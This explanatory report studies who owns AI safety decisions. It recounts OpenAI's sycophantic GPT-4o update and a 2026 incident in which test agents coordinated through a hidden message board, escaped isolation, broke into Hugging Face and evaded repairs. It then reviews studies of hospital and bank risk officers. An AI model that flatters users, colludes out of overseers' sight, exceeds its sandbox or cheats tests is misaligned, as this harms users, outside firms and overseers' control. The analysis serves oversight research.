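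On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Before the launch, OpenAI scored the model on standard sets of questions, checked it for dangerous answers, and A/B tested it with a small number of users, comparing how people responded to two versions. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". The scores generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some staff testers said it felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned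 about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the scores and A/B results and decided to launch, which it described a week later as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test results were a less independent check than they seemed, because they counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the signals that rewarded the model in training. Suppose a user's approval is the sum of how much the model helps and how much it flatters. If an update raises flattery by three points and lowers help by one, approval rises by two and the A/B test shows an improvement. Testing the model on more users would measure that gain more precisely but would not show where it came from. The testers who simply talked to the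 model were the most likely to notice the flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. Anyone who worked on one of those changes could therefore have reported in good faith that it was an improvement. OpenAI then evaluated the combined model, but did not say in its account who decided that the good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts.

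Before the withdrawal, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on indirect measurements or staff judgment, even when A/B tests looked good.

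That change gives the testers' opinions a formal place in the launch decision, but it does not give the testers the right to decide. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches, someone else still decides whether a vague sense that something is off is serious enough. A launch that OpenAI stopped despite good numbers would test the promise, but the company published its account too soon after the withdrawal to include one. When The New York Times later published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, the company was facing five wrongful death lawsuits.

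### From a sighting in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's second failure happened during internal tests of how well its models could hack. In one of these, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated computing environment to keep them offline. The models worked as agents, taking long sequences of actions without a person approving each one. Between May and July 2026, agents in training and testing left messages for one another on a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test.

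The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 makes it possible to set out what its staff knew and did.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Nothing that the company has described |
| June 27 | An automated alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
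| July 5–6 | Evidence that an intruder had administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new warning that the company has described | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face |

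The break-in took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own network led the company to discover who was behind the break-in. OpenAI describes the two attacks as separate. Without the attack on its own network, its staff might have taken considerably longer to make the connection.

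### Which warnings reached someone who could act

The clearest recorded case of missing ownership dates from late May, when a team saw the agents' message board but word of it apparently never reached anyone who treated it as a reason to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether it had a duty to tell anyone.

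On June 27 the responders understood the suspicious activity, at least in outline. They traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. On July 5 the leaders still did not know this, although on-call staff had established it eight days earlier.

OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. They may have expected a hacking test to produce hacking. Once they had traced the alert to ExploitGym, it had a known and apparently harmless cause. Knowing which test caused an alert does not establish whether the agents in that test are doing something they shouldn't, but the two are easy to confuse late in a shift. Giving the on-call staff more authority might not have changed the outcome, since nothing suggests that they wanted to stop the test and could not.

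By July 5 the evidence had reached people with authority, who treated it as a software break-in. They handled that problem competently by repairing the service, revoking the credentials and telling the software's maker about the flaw. But they did not know that the agents had been coordinating, so they had less reason to ask whether the agents would try again. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, a day after the tests resumed, and built a new message board that same day.

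The shared service had maintainers, who fixed it in two days, but apparently nobody was responsible for the behavior of the agents that had broken into it. A company can have an owner for every server, test and software package and still have no safety owner for the models that run across them.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI plans to make four additions to its incident-handling procedures. It will set severity levels that specify which model behaviors staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. It will also create a protocol for escalating alerts and employees' reports, specify which teams must respond, and clarify "decision rights" for pausing an activity, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart.

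These measures are well matched to what went wrong. Staff will have to escalate both kinds of behavior that the team saw in late May. Someone would also have to approve a restart like the one on July 7, and could ask what the agents had been trying to do.

OpenAI has also set a 30-minute limit for investigating its most severe alerts. These alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within that time that the alert is a false positive. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end a test if nobody answers the page.

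The rule depends on what counts as a false positive. On June 27 the alert was accurate, and the responders knew which test had caused it. If responders in the same position decide that hacking is normal in a hacking test, they can record a false positive and let the test continue without breaking the rule. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert raised when the agent had stayed within its permitted limits, whatever the test.

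Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule. Suppose responders get 40 severe pages a month and one in 200 is real. A responder who dismissed every page would be right 99.5 percent of the time and would make a mistake once every five months on average. The Australian train drivers in Sedlar and colleagues' review had the same problem. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the dismissed pages to notice the mistakes.

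There is little evidence so far of how well the remedies work. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring software, which scans the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, since a day is ample time for a 30-minute rule. But OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they would presumably do better on it than on an unfamiliar one.

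OpenAI's decisions to stop its own work are more persuasive than its plans, because OpenAI had to give something up. It paused part of the training of the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. These decisions show that the company can stop work once a break-in has become public, but they show less about whether an on-call engineer could stop a test on a Saturday, such as June 27.

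Another episode suggests that monitoring matters at least as much as decision rights. In an account of its long-running models, OpenAI describes an internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model, saw unwanted behavior that the usual tests had missed, and paused access. The ExploitGym tests had no such monitoring of the models' reasoning, so even an owner with full authority over them would have had to rely on network alerts and on colleagues who happened to notice something.

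### Was the behavior too new to recognize?

In its report, OpenAI attributes part of the delay to the novelty of the agents' behavior, which did not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident and took several kinds of specialist to recognize. The events of July 5 support this explanation. A security team treated what it saw as a security problem and solved it, but explaining why agents in separate tests were cooperating was a job for researchers who study model behavior.

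The incident's novelty is a poor explanation for how OpenAI responded in May. The company's report lists unauthorized network activity among the risks that the isolated environment was meant to prevent, so staff who saw agents on the internet without permission were seeing that control fail. OpenAI could have investigated the failure without a new category of incident or a theory about why agents write to each other.

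The company is also inconsistent about how much it concedes. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, whereas the blog post published the same day says they "should have". Both add that this is clear with hindsight. But the company admits only in the blog post that people had enough information at the time, since "could have" is compatible with nobody having done anything wrong.

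### Nine weeks of management decisions

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that the models' behavior is not the main story. (This is Stephanie Nguyen, not the lead author of *No One to Blame*.) They summarize a Princeton University report that treats the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents leads investigators to focus on a machine's psychology rather than on the people who set its goals and limits, which helps the company's legal defense. They count 64 days of operational failures, from May 26 to July 29, when OpenAI found and shut down the last copy of the models involved.

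Their focus is right for assigning ownership. People at OpenAI could have chosen differently on each of the dates they list, and an organization can change who makes such choices much faster than it can learn to predict its models. But the 64 days include two different problems. About 46 days passed between the first sighting and the start of the break-in, and only a decision in that period could have protected Hugging Face. During the last nine days, OpenAI knew what its agents had done but had difficulty finding and shutting down every copy.

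They also go further than the evidence when they describe the May warning as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden". OpenAI's report supports a narrower account, in which a team saw something in May and on-call staff judged in June that the test could continue. Nobody has shown that someone with the power to stop the tests knew about the message board and decided to carry on.

In their June 27 entry, they add that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the figure of 1,200 agents came from an outside investigation of the incident that concentrated on July 7 to 13. The figure therefore probably describes the second message board, and the responders in June may have seen something much smaller.

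Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also state that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. This is true in that OpenAI could have switched them off, but less true of partial measures, since the agents got around the July 5 repairs within days. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and that such behavior increased during training. A safety owner would need to know this, because it makes a second attempt after a repair more likely. The model's behavior and the managers' decisions are therefore not really competing explanations, since a safety owner's job is to make decisions that take the behavior into account.

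Incidents at other developers fit the conventional reading better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test, and that the model instead broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Anthropic said the same mistake by Irregular was behind three cases in which its own models hacked outside companies. Leaving internet access on was a fault regardless of the models' motives. Because one company wrote the instructions and another configured the network, someone needed to check before the test that the model could not reach a real-world target.

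### Evidence of schedule pressure

OpenAI's technical report does not discuss deadlines, so the evidence about them comes from journalists. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes another passage from the article, in which the employees said no additional security protocols followed.

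The emails weaken the argument from novelty. The two employees identified the gap in monitoring that OpenAI later acknowledged and began to close, although they did not predict that agents would build a message board. Unlike the sighting in May, their warning reached people who could act on it. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Security therefore had senior owners. According to the same summary, OpenAI responded that it takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and recognizes that it must improve faster.

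This is good evidence of schedule pressure on the testing program as a whole, but not that a deadline influenced the advice on June 27 or the restart on July 7. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch date depended on it directly, although a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Still, executives who have told staff to hurry may affect an on-call engineer's judgment without ever mentioning that engineer's test. Establishing that influence would require the messages people sent on those days, or their testimony.

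Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Repeated warnings are a sign of a persistent problem, but nearly any large company with a security team has them. Whether someone had to answer each warning matters more. Three researchers who had raised alarms about internal processes were dismissed in October, which Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues call telling. The dismissals will not have encouraged others to write warnings.

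### Normalization of deviance at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers already show all four of the mechanisms they found in earlier disasters. Commercial and national rivalry creates production pressure, which makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle. Good benchmark scores and earlier releases without a catastrophe provide false assurance. Safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information, so a finding may be recorded without affecting a decision. Independent oversight is weak, as it was at Boeing. NASA and Boeing drifted from mature procedures, but the leading AI companies have fewer settled standards to drift from because none of them is much more than a decade old.

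Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident only as evidence that models now escape containment. They do not examine who decided what at OpenAI. Their account fits OpenAI's decisions much better in some places than in others.

Structural secrecy fits best. One team knew about the message board in May and on-call staff knew in June, but leaders did not know in July, and there is no sign that anyone hid it. The emails support production pressure as an explanation. False assurance is harder to establish. Six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in without obvious harm to an outsider, which may well have made the tests look safe, but nobody at OpenAI is on record as having reasoned that way. By contrast, NASA's briefing charts show managers citing earlier flights as a reason to launch.

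Six weeks is also probably too short for the process Vaughan described, which depends on repetition. OpenAI's staff clearly accepted the agents' behavior once, on June 27. On July 5 they treated what they found as serious and took the service down within a day. That looks more like several groups each misjudging part of a new problem than like one group growing used to an old one. Alternatively, OpenAI's staff may have become used to agents misbehaving in tests generally. This is plausible because the company describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that it has to combat constantly. If so, the relevant history is years long, and little of it is public.

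Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the authority to delay or halt a deployment and preventing managers under pressure to ship from overriding them. In its plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who can stop a test, but not to choose people whose bosses have no stake in the release date. Barkett and colleagues also recommend that developers treat each successful release as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new safety evidence for every more capable model. This second recommendation would apply to the July 7 restart, since the service had just failed against these agents and restarting it required some positive evidence that the repairs would hold.

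*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay by Johann Rehberger, who researches security flaws in AI products, makes an argument about deployed agents that fits Vaughan's idea more closely. It discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent that reads them may obey. Developers know about this weakness and warn customers of it in their documentation, yet they give agents access to more and more data and tools, and customers increasingly trust the output. Rehberger attributes this to people mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

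A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can wait until the agent controls something worth stealing. A company can knowingly accept this risk without normalizing it. It may have reasonably decided that the agent is useful enough and that a person approves anything important. The difference is whether someone wrote down that decision and its conditions, and must review it when the agent gets more access, such as to payroll. Rehberger offers examples and an analogy but does not measure how many companies normalize the risk.

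### What self-written reports leave out

The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested with protections switched off that OpenAI's customers normally get, so the case is less relevant to an organization that buys a finished product. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The benefits department's assistant would have those protections, or similar ones. The department should worry more about the sequence of human decisions, in which one group saw a fault, a second explained it and a third fixed a related problem instead.

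OpenAI also had some control over what outsiders examined. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. That period began on the day the tests resumed, so it excluded the May sighting, the June advice and the response on July 5. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues note that the investigators also did not assess OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. Apart from what employees have told reporters, OpenAI is therefore the only source on the human decisions that matter most for ownership.

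Even an honest company has reasons to write carefully when it expects lawsuits. OpenAI's report refers to "responders", "leaders" and "an internal team", but doesn't explain their reasoning. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, questioned NASA's managers by name.

Published incidents are a poor basis for comparing developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. That figure depends on what developers notice and choose to reveal, so a company that monitors and publishes little will appear safer. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy analysis written soon after the break-in, notes that no federal rule required American developers to report incidents involving internal models.

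METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and study their training data. That access would help explain why agents misbehave, but investigators would also need interviews and internal messages to learn why an engineer let a test continue. Prosecutors may get that evidence before researchers do. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

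## Statistical studies of safety and risk officers in other fields

Researchers in medicine, finance and employment have compared large numbers of organizations over many years, including many that had no serious failures. They did not study AI, and they could not randomly assign officers to organizations, which would have been the cleanest test. Their estimates range from about a third fewer hospital infections to no measurable benefit in banks that were legally required to appoint risk officers.

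### Infection control in hospitals

Infections that patients catch in hospital are a good test of ownership, because surgeons, nurses and cleaners can all cause or prevent them, but none of them sees the total. In the 1970s, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began SENIC, a national study of whether infection control programs worked. *Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981) describes the design. The researchers sorted hospitals into 16 groups by how much each reported doing to control infections and to track them (surveillance). They estimated infection rates from 339,044 randomly selected patients admitted to 338 hospitals in 1970 or 1975–76.

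*The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) found that intensive programs were associated with lower rates of urinary tract infection, surgical wound infection, pneumonia and bloodstream infection. The effective programs combined organized surveillance and control, a trained and capable infection control physician, one infection control nurse per 250 beds, and a system for reporting infection rates to surgeons. Haley and colleagues estimated that programs with all these components reduced infections by 32 percent. In hospitals without effective programs, the infection rate rose by 18 percent between 1970 and 1976.

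The 32 percent reduction is probably relative to the number of infections expected without an effective program, since the researchers estimated that existing programs were preventing 6 percent of the nation's hospital infections and that universal adoption would prevent another 26 percent. On that reading, a hospital with 100 infections in 1970 would have had 118 in 1976 without an effective program and about 80 with one.

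Some of the hospitals "without effective programs" had someone in charge of infections. *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries* reports that few of the SENIC hospitals put every component in place, so a hospital could have an infection control nurse and still belong to the group whose infections were rising. SENIC is good evidence for a particular combination of staff, information and feedback, but much weaker evidence for giving someone the title.

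The components would depend on each other for practical reasons. A nurse responsible for 1,000 beds has no time to look for infections. Even a nurse who has time to count them cannot tell a surgeon to operate differently, and a surgeon who never hears the figures has no reason to think anything is wrong. The physician can explain the figures to other doctors and has enough standing to argue with them.

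A follow-up study, *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985), supports this explanation. It reports that more hospitals had acquired programs that worked against urinary, bloodstream and lung infections, but not against surgical wound infections. Over the same period, the share of hospitals that gave surgeons their own infection rates fell from 19 to 13 percent. The proportion of infections prevented nationally rose only from 6 to 9 percent. Because these are national trends, they do not prove that the lack of feedback held surgical programs back, but surgical infections are where one would expect it to matter.

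Later work on infection control also found that counting infections is not enough without acting on the results. *Impact of a multidimensional infection control approach on central line-associated bloodstream infections*, a study of intensive care units in Turkey, reports a substantial fall in infections. The researchers attribute it to better preventive care guided by surveillance data, not to surveillance itself. In *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections*, Gaynes, Richards and colleagues (2001) considered a link between measured rates and prevention essential to CDC's national reporting system, along with voluntary participation and confidentiality. People may count their failures more honestly when outsiders can't see the results, which somewhat weakens the case for public accountability as a solution.

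Effective infection control programs were also cheap. CDC estimated that a program cost $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars and would pay for itself if it prevented about 6 percent of infections. Yet few hospitals had such a program in the 1970s, perhaps partly because a hospital gains from preventing infections only if it bears their cost. Under prospective payment, in which the payer sets the fee in advance, the hospital bore nearly all of that cost. In the volunteer's dilemma, prospective payment therefore amounts to raising b for the one organization that can act.

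The main weakness of SENIC is that hospitals chose their own programs. Haley and colleagues accounted for other hospital and patient characteristics, but a hospital that hires enough nurses and shows surgeons their infection rates is probably well run in ways that are harder to measure. Some of the 18 percent rise may also reflect better detection. UT Southwestern's list of SENIC publications includes a paper on how American hospitals recognized more infectious disease between 1970 and 1976 because they used more diagnostic tests.

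### Stronger risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer's job resembles a chief AI officer's more closely than an infection control nurse's does, because it covers risk across a whole bank. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. Together they held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six facts, four about the officer and two about the board:

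- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. It was 4.7 percent across the sample. In a comparison between banks, those with an index one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4 percent lower the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over time, the estimate was 13.2 percent, which would reduce a typical bad day's fall from 4.7 percent to 4.1 percent, a useful but modest improvement. Banks with a higher index before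 the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

By 2008, every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer under the researchers' broad definition, so having one cannot explain which banks did well that year. Banks differed in how senior the officer was and how attentive the board was. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 percent of banks.

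The evidence on the officer's own power is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of the observations. Where the officer was paid less, Ellul and Yerramilli set the officer's relative pay just below that of the fifth executive. They argue that such estimates make a link with lower risk harder to find. They also replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight. Neither was significantly related to tail risk when they followed the same banks over time, so the combination predicted more than the officer measure alone, as in the hospitals. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight.

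A cautious bank may both avoid risk and hire a strong risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that suffered the worst falls during the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. To address this, the researchers predicted each bank's risk management index from what other banks of similar size had done after 1998, which the bank's own culture should not have affected. The index was still linked to tail risk. They still consider it very difficult to tell whether strong risk management restrains a bank or whether a change in the bank's appetite for risk leads to both stronger risk management and less risk-taking.

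### Risk officers and risky derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argued that chief risk officers helped make banks more dangerous. They studied how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of a bond. According to a University of Toronto article about the research, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and privately traded options and swaps, but not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

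Part of the explanation is what risk experts wanted. Banks valued them for preventing losses during the crises of the 1980s, but that skill seemed less important in the boom of the 1990s. Risk managers responded by presenting themselves as people who could increase profits by maximizing the return a bank earned for each unit of risk. Pernell told Newswise that they saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits." New laws in the early 2000s then led banks to promote these experts, who already favored the products that later caused trouble.

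The researchers call the rest of the explanation organizational licensing. Psychologists use "moral licensing" to mean that people who have done something virtuous tend to feel freer to misbehave afterwards. In a bank, appointing a chief risk officer is the virtuous act. Managers on the trading desks then feel that someone senior is looking after risk, so they police their own trades less. This resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among extra guards, although here one new person is enough for many others to relax.

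The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because derivative holdings do not show what a trader was thinking. The difference matters for anyone appointing an owner. If the officer's goals were the problem, the bank should have hired someone with different goals. But if licensing was the problem, even an ideal officer would have made the trading desks less careful, and the bank should have kept each desk answerable for its own risks. Canada's experience hints that goals or supervision mattered. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble, and Pernell wondered whether those officers had a different agenda or whether executives and investors kept them in line.

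A less damning possibility is that banks hired risk officers because they planned to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk management, and they interpret this partly as riskier banks building stronger defenses.

### Officers required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, let researchers study banks that had not appointed risk officers by choice. Rules under the act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

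*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer under the Dodd-Frank Act with banks that already had the required committee or officer when the act passed. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in risk in the second group from the change in the first. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis. For example, if risk fell by four points in the banks that had to appoint an officer and by five in those that already had one, the appointment would appear to have raised risk by one point.

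Risk fell in both groups, but no more in the banks that the law forced to change than in the others. For the chief risk officer requirement, Balasubramanyan and colleagues found an increase in share price volatility equal to 23 percent of the median. This estimate deserves little weight because only four banks had to appoint an officer, compared with 19 that already had one, and the increase was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. They also could not establish whether an officer had the required technical experience or reported to the people the rules specified, so they relied on job titles.

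*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the published version, extends the data to 2018. The researchers' summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), covers 120 versions of the analysis, with different measures of risk and comparison groups. The new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of them, significantly higher risk in 14 percent, and no significant change in 83 percent. If the requirement had no effect and the researchers used the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5 percent of versions, so the 3 percent is not evidence of a benefit. The results for officers still come from very few banks, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit.

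*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks did not become less risky when a law forced them to set up a board risk committee. Banks that had already set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially where the committee's members had more expertise in risk. Lower risk mainly meant smaller losses on the worst days, although these banks' share prices were more volatile in general. The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management. However, tasks that regulators required took up much of the time available for monitoring.

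Oversight may work only when an organization wants it, but there are other possible explanations. Banks that chose to have a committee may already have been better at managing risk, in which case the committee was a sign of their caution and did little by itself. The interviews do not settle this, because people who chair a committee rarely describe it as useless. Some banks may also have had no committee because they didn't need one. The audit committee of a bank that mostly makes ordinary loans can follow the losses in the accounts, so forcing such a bank to add a second committee would probably not change much.

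### Can the bank studies be reconciled?

The studies appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured about oversight | What they measured about risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the officer and board committee together | Share price falls on the worst days | Stronger oversight went with smaller falls |
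| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether a bank had a chief risk officer | Use of different kinds of derivatives | An officer went with more use of the riskiest kinds |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced a bank to add an officer or committee | Mainly the volatility of the share price | No reduction in risk |

A bank can hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days, because some derivatives offset other risks and a powerful risk officer may stop the worst trades while approving many more of the rest. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives did not have higher tail risk. Banks with strong oversight may therefore have had both more derivatives and smaller losses. This would reconcile the results, but it would also mean that derivative holdings are a poor measure of a bank's risk.

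How a study defines a risk officer also matters. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only people with "risk" in their titles, while Ellul and Yerramilli also counted people such as a chief credit officer with bank-wide responsibilities. A bank forced to appoint a chief risk officer in 2014 might already have had someone doing the job under another title, in which case the new title would have changed little.

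It is therefore reasonable to believe that senior, well-connected risk managers helped some banks and that appointing one to satisfy a regulator usually did not help. The first claim rests on a carefully tested association, and the second on small samples. Neither justifies telling a board that an appointment alone will make the bank safer.

### Responsibility for diversity at work

A study of employment, co-written by one of the same researchers, had a more encouraging result. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined federal workforce records for 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each employer had adopted various diversity measures. They examined whether the proportions of white women, Black women and Black men in management later rose.

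Measures that made somebody responsible for progress, such as diversity staff, committees and affirmative action plans, led to the broadest increases. Training managers to be less biased and evaluating them on diversity were the least effective, and mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. All four worked better in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility. Someone whose job is to raise a number will still be following up on it a year after a training session ends.

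The comparison suggests a reason diversity staff succeeded where Dobbin thinks risk officers failed. Diversity staff were supposed to increase the numbers the researchers measured, whereas chief risk officers were supposed to reduce danger but, by Dobbin's account, tried to increase returns. The result also complicates the case for a single named owner, since committees were among the measures that worked.

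These employers chose their measures too, and a company that hires diversity staff may already be determined to change. Following the same workplaces over time controls for permanent differences between them, but not for changes such as a new chief executive who both creates a committee and promotes more women. The researchers also had to rely on employers' recollections of when they had adopted each measure. Managers are far easier to count than harmful AI outputs, and a company can promote someone without waiting for a vendor, as it may have to when correcting an AI system.

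### Personal liability for British bankers

Britain has gone further than most countries in holding managers personally accountable for the areas they own. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalize a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that person's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had taken such steps, so the regulator must prove they did not.

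When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behavior. Their answers deserve some weight because regulated firms usually complain readily about costs. But the firms were answering their own supervisor, and people who had just spent months writing statements of responsibilities may have seen an improvement that an outsider would not find in the firm's conduct.

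Measuring conduct directly is much harder. The regime covered the whole banking sector at once, which left no similar British banks to compare against. Researchers could compare banks with insurers in the years before insurers joined, but other events affected the two industries differently. Enforcement figures don't help either, because a small number of penalties might mean that managers have become careful or that regulators seldom pursue them.

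The regime can hold managers personally responsible for how they oversee a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £80,000 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier responsible for much of the work. An owner in that position cannot rely solely on the vendor's assurance that the system is ready. The case does not show whether fear of a fine makes other managers check more carefully or only keep better records of their checks.

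### Why good officers can look bad

Selection bias affects nearly all these studies, because organizations with officers differ from those without. Bank Director's *When do you need a chief risk officer* cites a 2026 survey in which 61 percent of banks with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets had a chief risk officer, compared with 96 percent of those with $5 billion to $10 billion. Studies that compare banks with and without an officer are therefore partly comparing large banks with small ones. Researchers can adjust for size, but it is harder to adjust for a bank's caution, which its accounts don't record.

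Reverse causation arises when trouble leads an organization to appoint an owner. An organization that names an AI safety owner after a scandal will look worse than one that never needed to, even if the owner is excellent. Appointing an owner after trouble can also make the owner look more effective than they are. If the benefits department's assistant averages 40 wrong answers a week, and the errors are independent, it will give 50 or more in about 7 percent of weeks by chance. A director who appoints an owner after one of those weeks will probably see errors fall the next week, whatever the owner does.

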